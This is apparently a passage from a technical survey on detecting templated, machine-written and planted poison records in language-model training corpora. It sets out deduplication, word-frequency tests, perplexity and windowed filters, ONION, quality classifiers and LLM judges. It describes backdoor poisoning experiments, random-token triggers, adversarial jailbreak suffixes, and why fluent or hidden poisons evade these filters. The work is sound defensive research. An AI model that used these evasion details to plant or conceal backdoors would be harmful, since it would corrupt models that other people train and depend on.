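A template can also be a grammatical pattern with no fixed words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective, and searched for repeated sequences of these tags. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share the same sequence, but the only word they have in common is "a".

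They defined a syntactic template as a sequence of tags that occurs at least τ times in a corpus. In practice, they took the 100 most frequent sequences of a given length, from four to eight tags. They measured how well the tag sequence compresses, the share of texts with at least one template, and the number of templates per word. The last measure corrects for length, since a longer text is more likely to contain a template by chance.

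Among summaries of film reviews, 95% of those written by language models contained a template of six tags, compared with an average of 38% for the human-written summaries and the reviews themselves. The gap was much smaller in medical evidence reviews, at 88.3% for models and 83.3% for people. Medical reviewers follow a standard format, so a high rate of templates can simply reflect the conventions of a field.

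A lower template rate does not guarantee that people wrote the text either. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) applied the measure to two sets of stories written by language models. The rate was 100% in TinyStories and 88.9% in SimpleStories, whose makers had tried to increase variety. Shaib and colleagues do not claim that syntactic templates can identify machine-written text. They worked only with English, and the software that assigns the tags makes mistakes.

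Their study does show that models learn templates from pretraining data. They collected the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma. These included 75% of the templates that OLMo-7B, a model trained on Dolma, produced, but only 34% of randomly chosen sequences. In another experiment, they gave OLMo-7B the beginnings of passages that occur often in Dolma. The continuation matched the original word for word in 5.3% of cases and tag for tag in 6.4%.

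One of the extra matches came from a property listing. The original gave average industrial rents of $5.94 and $5.63 per square foot in Peterson. OLMo-7B had learned the template but wrote the same sentences with $13.92 in place of both figures.

### Template-made articles in Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia

The largest case of templated text in this section is the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, which Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024) examined in *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*. It had 1.62 million articles, about 400,000 more than the main Arabic edition. Two registered users had created over 95% of the Egyptian Arabic articles. A few users had filled simple templates with English text translated by Google Translate, and nobody had checked the results. Wikipedia's records listed the creators as people, so a search for bot accounts would have missed them.

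Repeated phrases gave the templates away. Alshahrani and colleagues counted the most common n-gram of each length in three Arabic editions, after leaving out articles of fewer than 50 words:

| Edition | Most common 5-gram | Most common 10-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 141,880 | 38,790 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 222,964 | 222,935 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 5,172 | 2,586 |

In ordinary text, a longer phrase recurs much less often than a shorter one. In the Egyptian edition, the ten-word phrase recurs almost as often as the five-word one, because both belong to longer fixed passages that explain astronomical terms such as right ascension. If each templated article contains the passage once, about 30% of the 736,158 remaining articles come from this family of templates. The test needs no labels or reference corpus, but it worked so well here because the group of templated articles was very large.

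Alshahrani and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise individual articles. They had no list of template-made articles, so they used rules to label the training and test data. The human-written group contained articles from before December 2019 with more than five edits and more than three editors, at least half of them human. The template-translated group contained later articles by the two users, with fewer than five edits and fewer than three editors, most of them bots. The researchers drew 10,000 articles from each group, trained on 80% and tested on the rest.

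All five types of classifier reached 100% accuracy with the number of editors as the only input, but this result is circular because the number of editors was part of the labelling rule. The results using only embeddings of the articles are more informative, with accuracies between 88.9% and 99.3%. These figures may still be inflated, because the groups probably also differ in subject, and a classifier could do well by recognising articles about galaxies. The classifiers' accuracy is also unknown for the 569,706 articles that fitted neither rule.

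Developers still use this encyclopedia as a source. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which presents language models for Egyptian Arabic, lists among its data the September 2024 edition, which has more than 1.6 million pages.

### Deduplication by meaning

Embeddings offer a way to find texts that have similar content in different words. The best-known procedure is SemDeDup, from 2023. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes how it groups embeddings into clusters and then searches each cluster for pairs above a similarity threshold. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

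cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Clustering keeps the number of comparisons manageable. Ten million documents make about 50 trillion pairs, but 10,000 clusters of 1,000 documents contain only 5 billion pairs between them.

*ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a model for text about manufacturing, used MinHash and then SemDeDup on documents selected from FineWeb, removing about 80% of them. With its 20 bands of 20 hashes, the MinHash step would match two Elmsworth articles only 0.03% of the time. SemDeDup, which compares embeddings, would probably catch them, because changing three words out of 60 should barely change an embedding.

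*CuraWeb* (2026) studied a much larger web corpus and, after n-gram deduplication, still found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, with duplication rates as high as 99.96%. A fixed cutoff, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95, removed useful technical documents, so *CuraWeb* replaced it with a weighted vote for pairs with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00.

Embedding a whole corpus takes a lot of compute. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 H100 GPU hours to run an embedding-based quality classifier over FineWeb, and deduplication would also require searching for similar pairs. MinHash, by contrast, runs on CPUs. Smaller embedding models need far less compute. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the SemHash library can process 1.8 million records in 83 seconds on a CPU. At that speed, C4 would take just under five hours, though web pages may well be longer than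 the records in that benchmark, and search time may not scale linearly.

Lowering the similarity threshold catches freer rewordings, but it also groups independent pages on the same subject. Twenty independently written guides to growing tomatoes may have very similar embeddings. Conversely, planted records that promote the same shop on pages about tomatoes, plumbing and tax returns will probably fall into different clusters, so the program will never compare them.

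## Word frequencies compared with a reference corpus

Planted pages about tomatoes, plumbing and tax returns may have nothing in common except the name of the shop they promote. A program can find that name by counting how often each word and phrase occurs in the whole corpus and comparing the counts with those in a reference corpus. The reference corpus is a collection that is trusted or at least typical, such as an older snapshot of the web.

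### Frequency ratios

If a string occurs a times in a suspect corpus of size c, and b times in a reference corpus of size d, its frequency ratio is

r = (a/c) / (b/d).

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) gives word frequencies for scientific writing. "Delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, a ratio of 68. "Advancements" rose from 12.49 to 47.17, a ratio of 3.8, but its absolute increase was more than twice as large. Ratios favour rare words and differences favour common ones, so it makes sense to calculate both.

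If the string never occurs in the reference corpus, the ratio is infinite, whether the suspect corpus contains the string once or 250 times. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant k to both counts. With k = 1 and two corpora of equal size, a string that occurs once scores 2 and one that occurs 250 times scores 251. With k = 0.5, the scores are 3 and 501. Because the constant is arbitrary, a smoothed ratio can rank strings but doesn't show how likely an excess is to be due to chance.

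### The log-likelihood test

The log-likelihood test, or G test, does address chance. If the string were equally common in both corpora, the expected counts would be

E₁ = c(a + b)/(c + d) and E₂ = d(a + b)/(c + d).

UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, a web tool from a research centre at Lancaster University, compares these with the actual counts:

G = 2 [a ln(a/E₁) + b ln(b/E₂)].

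A count of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the test needs no smoothing. When there is no real difference, G exceeds 3.8 about 5% of the time and 6.6 about 1% of the time.

*Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) recommended tests of this type because older tests, which assume that counts follow a normal distribution, greatly exaggerate the significance of rare words. If a word has an expected count of 0.01 in a sample of 100 words, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1%, but the normal approximation gives about 3 × 10⁻²³. This matters because, according to Dunning, words that occur less than once in 50,000 words make up 20–30% of typical newswire text.

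The G test also assumes that occurrences are independent, which is only roughly true. A page that repeats one string 250 times adds as much to the count as 250 pages that each use it once. Counting documents instead of occurrences avoids this problem, so from here on a, b, c and d are numbers of documents.

### A planted string and a new pushchair

Suppose somebody plants the string "quern-5581-ostler" in 250 documents of a billion-document corpus, and a reference corpus of the same size doesn't contain it. Then E₁ is 125 and

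G = 2 × 250 × ln(250/125) = 347.

If the string were equally common in both corpora, each of the 250 documents containing it would be as likely to be in one as in the other. The chance that all of them would be in the suspect corpus is 2⁻²⁵⁰, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶.

Suppose a manufacturer launched a pushchair called the Tavonelle after the reference corpus was complete, and 250 pages in the suspect corpus mention it. Its counts are also 250 and 0, so it has the same ratio and the same G. The test finds both strings, and no threshold can separate them.

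Real words that nobody planted can also have very high scores. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared the share of abstracts containing each word with the share forecast from earlier years. The ratio of actual to forecast share was 28.0 for "delves" in 2024, but it reached 40.4 for "zika" in 2017, after an outbreak of the virus, and exceeded 1,000 for some words connected with the COVID pandemic.

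The result also depends on the size of the reference corpus. If it had only 10 million documents, we would expect to find the planted string there about 2.5 times even if the string were equally common in both corpora. The chance of finding none would be about 8%, and G would be only 5.0.

### Testing millions of strings at once

A large corpus may contain 100 million different strings to test. With a G cutoff of 6.6, chance alone would produce about a million false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable probability of a false positive by the number of tests. For an overall probability of 5%, each string's p-value must be at most 0.05/10⁸, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a G of about 39. The planted string passes easily. With a reference corpus of equal size, even a string found in 31 documents of the tested corpus and none of the reference would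 pass, since the probability of that split by chance is 2⁻³¹, or 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position in the list. It then flags the strings corresponding to that probability and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the flagged strings are flagged by chance.

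Both corrections account only for differences that arise by chance, but most differences between two large corpora are real and harmless. Suppose a common word occurs in 10.1 million documents of the suspect corpus and 10 million of the reference. The ratio is only 1.01, but G is about 498, higher than for the planted string. An analyst should therefore require a minimum ratio as well as a minimum G.

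Kobak and colleagues ran the same comparison for each year from 2013 and set their thresholds so that most pre-pandemic words fell well below them. From 2013 to 2019, no word's share of abstracts exceeded its forecast by more than one percentage point. Thresholds set this way allow for normal changes in vocabulary, which a correction for chance does not. The equivalent for a web corpus would be to set thresholds by first comparing pairs of older snapshots.

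Counting can itself introduce errors. A web corpus contains too many different long phrases to keep in memory, so Elazar and colleagues store the counts under hashes of the phrases. Two phrases with the same hash then share one count. If a planted phrase shares its hash with a common phrase from the reference corpus, it will appear to be common there too. A larger hash table makes this less likely.

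### Sources and dates

Splitting the corpus by date can reveal an excess that is too small to detect overall. Suppose an ordinary phrase occurs in 100,000 of a billion reference documents, and planted records raise its count in the suspect corpus from 100,000 to 100,250. G is 0.3, which is no evidence of planting. If the suspect documents are spread evenly over 250 weeks, about 400 documents contain the phrase in a normal week. If all the planted records date from one week, that week has 650, and comparing it with the reference gives a G of about 131. Testing every string in every week multiplies the number of tests by 250, but raises the Bonferroni cutoff only from 39 to about 50.

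The same calculation works for websites. According to Elazar and colleagues, even the largest domain in C4 supplies less than 0.05% of the documents, so a domain that supplies 200 of the 250 documents containing a phrase is far above its usual share. In RedPajama, however, arxiv.org, a site for scientific preprints, supplies more than 12% of the documents, so about 30 of 250 would be normal even for a phrase unconnected with science. A particle physics term might appear almost entirely in documents from arxiv.org.

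A new phrase that appears on many unrelated sites in the same week is also suspicious, because writers who have no contact with each other rarely invent the same phrase at the same time. They probably have a common source, which could be someone planting records, a news agency or the launch of the Tavonelle pushchair. Grouping gives an analyst a short list of pages, and a few minutes of reading should be enough to find the pushchair's maker and price.

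Dates in a web crawl are less precise than in this example. The crawler records when it fetched a page, which can be months after someone wrote it, so pages written in a single week may be spread over several crawls.

### Measuring a collection without judging its documents

Word frequencies can also show that a collection contains machine-written text even when nobody can tell which documents are affected. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) studied papers in PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical research. In December 2025, "these" occurred in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018–2022 trend. They attribute the extra 17 percentage points to large language models (LLMs).

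Finding "these" in a single abstract doesn't show that a human didn't write it, because a third of human-written abstracts contain the word. But in a collection of 10,000 abstracts, the standard error of the share is only about half a percentage point, so a gap of 17 points is far too large to be chance.

To turn the gap into an estimate, let α be the share of machine-written documents, and let q, p_H and p_A be the shares of all, human-written and machine-written documents that contain the word. Then q = (1 − α)p_H + αp_A, so

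α = (q − p_H) / (p_A − p_H).

If a word occurs in 2% of human sentences, 12% of machine-written ones and 3% of the sentences in a mixed collection, then α, the machine-written share of the collection, is (3 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 10%. As a detector of machine-written sentences, the word has a recall of 12% and a false positive rate of 2%. It is too weak to pick out individual sentences, but estimating α requires only those two rates and the word's frequency in the collection.

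Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, extended this idea to all adjectives at once and applied it to peer reviews. For the human side, they used reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2022. For the machine side, they gave an LLM the reviewing instructions and the papers and had it write reviews. They calculated how often each adjective occurred in the sentences of each set. Multiplying these frequencies, as if the adjectives were independent, gave each sentence x a probability P(x) under human writing and Q(x) under machine writing. The estimate of α is the value that maximises

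Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

over all sentences in the collection.

In tests on mixtures with known shares of machine-written text, the error was below 1.8 percentage points for two conferences and below 2.4 for a third. The best method that classifies texts individually had errors of 6.2 points on similar reviews and 11.2 on reviews from other conferences.

For ICLR reviews, the estimate rose from 1.6% of sentences before ChatGPT to 10.6% in 2024. It was 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, and did not increase significantly for the *Nature* journals. Using ChatGPT only to correct spelling and grammar barely changed the estimate, so the method mainly measures heavier rewriting.

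Q is the weak point, because nobody knows which models and prompts people used. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two mixture studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 gave estimates of 35% and 18%.

### Excess vocabulary

Kobak and colleagues avoided this problem by not using machine-written samples. They examined 26,657 words in 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For each word, they extended the 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared the forecast with the actual share of 2024 abstracts that contained the word.

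The study found 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, the previous peak. The excess words from the pandemic were nearly all related to content, such as "respiratory", whereas those from 2024 were mostly related to style, such as "intricate". This suggests that the 2024 increase came from a change in how people wrote rather than from a new subject.

They then counted the abstracts that contained at least one style word from a given set. The share was 13.6 percentage points above the forecast for a set of 291 rare words, and 13.4 points above it for a separate set of ten common words. They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The true share could be higher, since an edited abstract may contain none of the chosen words, or might have contained one even without an LLM.

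Grouping by source helps here too. The lower bound reached 41% for computational papers from China. Liang and colleagues' estimate was slightly but consistently higher for peer reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline.

Holzwarth and colleagues tightened the lower bound in 2026. Since p_A can't be more than 1,

α ≥ (q − p_H) / (1 − p_H).

For "these", this gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%, instead of 17%. They combined marker words into sets of different sizes, excluded sets with large standard errors, and used the remaining set with the highest bound.

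| Collection | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews, share of sentences | 2024 conference | 10.6% | Liang and colleagues |
| PubMed abstracts | 2024 | at least 13.5% | Kobak and colleagues |
| PubMed Central abstracts | 2024 | 31% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| PubMed Central abstracts | December 2025 | 68% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| PubMed Central full papers | December 2025 | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |

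The 89% is the share of papers with signs of LLM use anywhere in the text, so it doesn't mean that models wrote 89% of the text.

In simulations, the new method was accurate to within two percentage points. But the simulations used the true human word frequencies, while the real estimates depend on a forecast of them. One set of marker words occurred in 83% of full papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. The formula gives 71% if the rate in human writing stayed at 83%, but 58% if it rose to 88%. The human rate could drift in either direction, because people may pick up words from LLMs or avoid words now associated with them.

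### Choosing a reference corpus

A recent web crawl is no longer a clean sample of human writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of eligible pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by using older crawls that should contain almost no such text.

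If a share ρ of the reference is machine-written but an analyst treats all of it as human, the estimate becomes (α − ρ)/(1 − ρ) instead of the true share α. With ρ at 24%, a collection that is 40% machine-written would appear to be 21% machine-written. The comparison can also miss a planted string entirely, because if the same 250 pages are in both corpora, the ratio is 1 and G is zero.

An older reference is less likely to contain the planted pages, but it also lacks the legitimate words that have appeared since. A reference built only from large institutions and platforms would also be cleaner, but it would make the vocabulary of a small roofing firm look unusual. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6% for pages on the most central domains in the web's network of links and 27.5% for those on the least central.

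Repeating the estimate with a different reference corpus is one way to measure how much the choice of reference affects the result. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates AI use in academic papers first with the same benchmark for all papers, then with a separate benchmark for each combination of country and field. As a check, it also applies both methods to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

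Even an ideal reference corpus doesn't help if the trigger consists of ordinary words. In the earlier example of an ordinary phrase, 250 extra uses disappear among 100,000 normal ones unless the records also share a date or a source. Testing longer phrases can help if the combination of words is new, but most long phrases in any corpus are new, so the list of candidates becomes enormous. If planted records share no unusual wording, there is no excess to find. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a word-frequency filter caught most of a conventional poison but at most 6% of a hidden one.

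## Scores from language models

A language model's score for a text depends on how well the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Shuffling the words of a news article into nonsense therefore changes its score, but not its single-word counts. The score needs no separate reference corpus because the model's own training text serves as the reference.

### Perplexity as a filter

A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. For a text of N tokens, the average cost is

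b = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

and the perplexity is 2ᵇ. If every token has a probability of 1/8, the average cost is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8. The worked examples below assume 3 bits for ordinary prose. The real figure depends on the model and the text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured a median perplexity of 42 for FineWeb documents, or 5.4 bits per token.

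In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) used perplexity to sort pages from Common Crawl. For each of 48 languages, they trained a 5-gram model on Wikipedia and split the pages into three equal parts by perplexity. A 5-gram model predicts each token from the previous four and runs quickly on ordinary processors. English word embeddings trained on the low-perplexity third scored 77.9 on a word-analogy test, compared with 62.0 for the high-perplexity third.

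The high-perplexity third contained keyword lists, but also chatty blog comments and specialist forums whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues therefore removed nothing based on this score and let users decide what to filter.

Other developers do set a cutoff. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes synthetic pretraining data for Indian languages, sets it at the 80th percentile of perplexity in a set of clean texts, which rejects a fifth of them. The developers then raised the cutoff by hand for languages where it rejected good writing.

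### High and low scores

A high perplexity score can simply mean that a text contains rare facts. *POINTS* (2024), a paper on vision-language models, sorted training items by perplexity and kept the lowest fifth. The highest fifth was not obviously worse, but it often contained details such as game version numbers and computer serial numbers.

Stock phrases and templates are at the other end. After "All rights reserved. No part of this publication may be", a good model gives "reproduced" a probability close to 1, so the word scores close to 0 bits. Repetition inside a document also lowers scores. In the list of four mugs, suppose each word is one token and the first line averages 3 bits per word. In the other three lines, the fixed words might score only 0.1 bits each, and the names and numbers 6 bits each. The average for the list is then about 1.5 bits per word, half the normal figure.

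This reduction requires a model that uses the earlier lines as context. A 5-gram model uses only the last four tokens, so it would give the fourth line's fixed wording about the same score as the first line's. If each mug has its own page, even a large model will predict the fixed wording well only if it learned the template from its training data.

Some developers discard both the lowest- and highest-scoring examples. *SynthCoder* (2025) removed the lowest and highest 5% of its code-completion examples, on the grounds that the model had already learned the first group and the second contained more errors. If used to detect planted records, a cut at the low end would remove standard licences, common recipes and well-known quotations along with templates.

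### Gibberish and dilution

Perplexity works best for detecting gibberish. In the 250-document backdoor experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the poisoned documents contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text and 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000.

If a model gave all 200,000 tokens the same probability, each random token would cost log₂ 200,000, or 17.6 bits. A model that favours some tokens over others does worse on random ones, so 17.6 is the lowest average it can expect. A document with 200 ordinary tokens and 650 random ones therefore averages at least

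(200 × 3 + 650 × 17.6) / 850 = 14.2 bits.

Its perplexity is over 18,000, compared with 8 for ordinary prose, so almost any cutoff would flag it. But according to Zhang and colleagues, published curation pipelines don't use a perplexity filter.

A short odd passage in a long page is much harder to find. If 50 tokens at 6 bits each occur in a page of 1,300 tokens, the average is

(1,250 × 3 + 50 × 6) / 1,300 = 3.1 bits.

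The page's perplexity rises only from 8 to 8.7, less than the expected difference between a recipe and a tax guide. Even ten random tokens would raise the page's average loss by only about 0.1 bits per token.

### Scoring by window

The usual remedy is to score short windows and use the highest score. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which deals with manipulated product descriptions, averages surprisal over non-overlapping windows of ten tokens and flags a text if any window's average exceeds the cutoff. In the 1,300-token page, the 50 unusual tokens fill at least four windows, each averaging 6 bits per token instead of 3.

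Scoring each window separately produces more false alarms, because every window is another chance to exceed the cutoff. Suppose one ordinary window in a thousand exceeds it. A page of 1,300 tokens has 130 windows, so if they are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the cutoff is 1 − 0.999¹³⁰, or 12%. To flag only 1% of ordinary pages, the analyst would have to raise the cutoff until just one ordinary window in 13,000 exceeded it. A window with two surnames and a postcode may well score above 6 bits per token, so the higher cutoff could miss the odd passage again.

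Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured this trade-off on chatbot prompts, which are much shorter than web pages. An optimisation program had added 20 tokens of near-gibberish to harmful requests. Scoring the whole prompt caught at least 99% of these requests for each of five models, and scoring ten-token windows caught all of them. The whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter wrongly flagged 8.9%. With one of the models, the false-alarm rate was 5.7% for the whole-prompt filter and 16.2% for the windowed filter.

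The windowed filter was more useful when the program also tried to keep perplexity low. Nearly all the resulting prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Windows of ten tokens worked best on average for added strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and formulas naturally have high perplexity, and all of these are common in web corpora. Comparing parts of the same text can help avoid flagging them. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits each text into two chunks and looks for an unusual difference between their perplexities, with limits set so that at most 2.5% of clean texts fall outside them. A page of dense chemistry should score high in both halves, whereas the two halves of the earlier gibberish document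 average 10.7 and 17.6 bits. The method also checks the higher of the two scores, because a text that is gibberish throughout would show little difference between its chunks.

Large chunks still dilute the signal, however. If all 50 unusual tokens are in one half of the 1,300-token page, the halves average 3.0 and 3.2 bits.

### Removing one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*, went down to single words. Their method computes the perplexity p₀ of a sentence, then removes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is

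fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

A high score means the sentence becomes much more predictable without the word. The score was originally meant for cleaning sentences before they went to a classifier that might be backdoored, but the same calculation works on training records.

In Qi and colleagues' examples from film reviews, the meaningless trigger "mb" scored 86.88, slightly below the 86.90 for the word "soccer" in an unpoisoned review. Across all the poisoned reviews in this test, they report 76% recall and 56% precision for trigger words. When the method removed the trigger, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 18%.

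Those figures come from sentences that all contained a trigger. The method also removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence, mostly rare ones. In a corpus of a million clean sentences and 250 poisoned ones, it would remove about 630,000 harmless words and 190 triggers, a precision of 0.03%. It also needs a separate calculation for every word, which would take a lot of compute for a whole corpus.

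The method was less effective against a trigger that was a complete sentence, probably because removing one word leaves the rest in place. Qi and colleagues also expected it to work poorly on triggers that fit their context. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) retested the method and found that some newer backdoors still succeeded 98–100% of the time with it applied.

### Quality classifiers

Perplexity measures how similar a document is to the text the model learned from. A quality classifier learns to separate examples that the developers consider good from examples they consider ordinary or bad. It then scores every document, and the pipeline keeps those above a cutoff.

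A quality classifier's scores depend on the examples of good text used to train it. Wikipedia is a common choice, and *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such classifiers may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language. According to *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024), the DataComp-LM project instead trained its classifier to distinguish Common Crawl pages from two preferred sources: OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier therefore gives higher scores to clear explanations, whether or not they are correct.

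Zhang and colleagues tested this classifier on text from Poison Fountain, a web service that sends crawlers generated text and code containing deliberate errors. The classifier kept 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. Filtering with this classifier alone would therefore make this kind of poison almost four times as common in the corpus. Much of the Poison Fountain text resembles technical documentation, which may partly explain why the classifier kept so much of it.

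Rejection by a classifier is also weak evidence that a page is suspect, because rejection is so common. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports that the classifier for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, discarded about 98.7% of the data.

Developers may also come to rely less on such filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models with enough parameters and training steps reached a lower loss (average prediction error) when trained on the unfiltered pool than on the filtered versions. The comparison provides little evidence about poisoning, because a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger may not raise the loss.

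### Language models as judges

An analyst can also ask a language model whether a record looks harmful or useless. Unlike perplexity scoring, this method lets the analyst give instructions, such as a description of the kind of poison to look for.

*Phantom Transfer* uses a judge in two stages. It first shows a model a random sample of up to 1,000 training records and asks whether they contain a suspicious theme. It then uses the answer to write instructions for checking each record. This design suits a small training set with a large share of poisoned records. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing any of them, and the judge would have no theme to look for. In another version, the researchers give the judge a full description of the poison instead.

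The wording of the instructions can change the result greatly. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with four different instructions on 10,054 prompts, some containing hidden commands. The last column shows the precision that the formula gives for a collection in which one record in 1,000 is bad.

| Instructions | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
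|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Name the type of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Include three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Act as a "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |

The version with the highest recall had the lowest precision and flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one set. But the emails were prompts rather than pretraining records, and a larger model might do better.

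Cost is another obstacle. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan measured a cost of $3.42 per thousand documents for a model that saw only 400 characters of each (*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, 2026). At that rate, one pass over C4 would cost about $1.25 million, or roughly a seventh of that at raw token prices.

### An agent that audits a corpus

Šuppa and colleagues had a language model write rules for finding bad documents instead of judging every document itself. They built an agent, a language model that can call tools repeatedly and decide what to do next, and had it examine the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. They told it to look for systematic defects but didn't name any.

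The agent had eleven tools. It could read at most 300 documents, but database queries on document metadata, such as counts by website, date or language score, did not count towards this limit. When it suspected a problem, it wrote a database condition to select the affected documents, counted them, read a sample and saved the condition as a test that others could rerun.

In the first run, free queries led the agent to two hosting domains that together held 1.4 million documents. It sampled these, found incoherent pages made of scraped fragments, and saved the finding. Three runs each used 173 to 197 reads and cost $2.21 to $2.84, and together they produced seven distinct findings. A native Slovak speaker then labelled samples without knowing which finding they came from. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly Slovak or was unusable as text.

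| Finding | Share of corpus | Documents labelled | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free hosting | 5.32% | 19 | 74% |
| Adult spam, incoherent text | 0.39% | 19 | 84% |
| Adult spam, keyword pages | 0.36% | 12 | 83% |
| Machine-translated articles | 0.28% | 14 | 7% |
| Adult spam, network of doorway pages | 0.20% | 20 | 100% |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 21 | 81% |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 53% |
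| Random documents, for comparison | – | 25 | 8% |

The precision figures are rough because the samples are small. The 95% interval for the content farm is 51% to 88%. The three adult-spam findings overlap, and so do the two about Czech, which leaves four separate phenomena. The labels confirm three of them.

The content farm had passed the earlier filters. Its pages had an average language score of 0.98 and almost no near-duplicates, and 86.6% of them would have passed much stricter limits. In one crawl from early 2023, the farm supplied 38.7% of Slovak documents.

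The agent had noticed hundreds of unrelated websites publishing what seemed to be the same health articles, translated from Russian. The labels show that a reader who sees one article at a time finds the Slovak acceptable, which doesn't refute the agent's observation.

The agent was not clearly better than simpler sampling at finding rules. When the researchers gave the same model the 300 documents with the lowest language scores, it produced four confirmed rules for $1.03, compared with two or three per agent run. The agent's advantage was measuring each problem across the whole corpus. All seven rules together now run in 0.7 seconds because they use only metadata from earlier processing.

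Nobody knows the recall of these rules. The smallest finding covers 31,795 documents, over a hundred times as many as a planted group of 250. A random sample of 300 would contain about 16 pages from the content farm but would have less than a 0.3% chance of containing any of the 250 planted documents. The agent could find a group that small only if the metadata pointed to it, for instance because all the pages came from one website.

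### Fluent text

Perplexity and quality scores measure how ordinary a text is, not whether it is true or harmless. If the keeper of the weather station invents a temperature of 11.2 °C when the true value was 11.9 °C, a language model should assign the two numbers similar probabilities. The page that promotes the seed merchant's shop is well written and accurate, so a classifier trained to favor clear explanations should score it highly.

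A model trained on text about a subject can assign a low probability to a false statement about it. One Poison Fountain text reports on a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. If the wrong name had 13 bits more surprisal than "Houston", it would raise the average for a 100-token report by 0.13 bits per token, no more than a correct but unfamiliar name would.

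Three people checked 158 text documents from Poison Fountain for Zhang and colleagues and found invented facts, broken logic or other errors in 69.6% of them. Yet the median perplexity of the service's text was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore discard more than half of the FineWeb documents if it were strict enough to remove half of the poison. Removing the most predictable text instead wouldn't be safe either. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), planted passages about finance were also more predictable than clean ones, but such a filter would have removed reliable passages too.

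Judge models respond to style, though in principle they could also check the facts. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a judge model caught up to 100% of clumsy or openly manipulative documents but missed fluent ones. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same definition of an error as their human annotators. The models' agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. A similar measure of agreement among the three annotators gave 0.92.

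## Clusters and outliers in model representations

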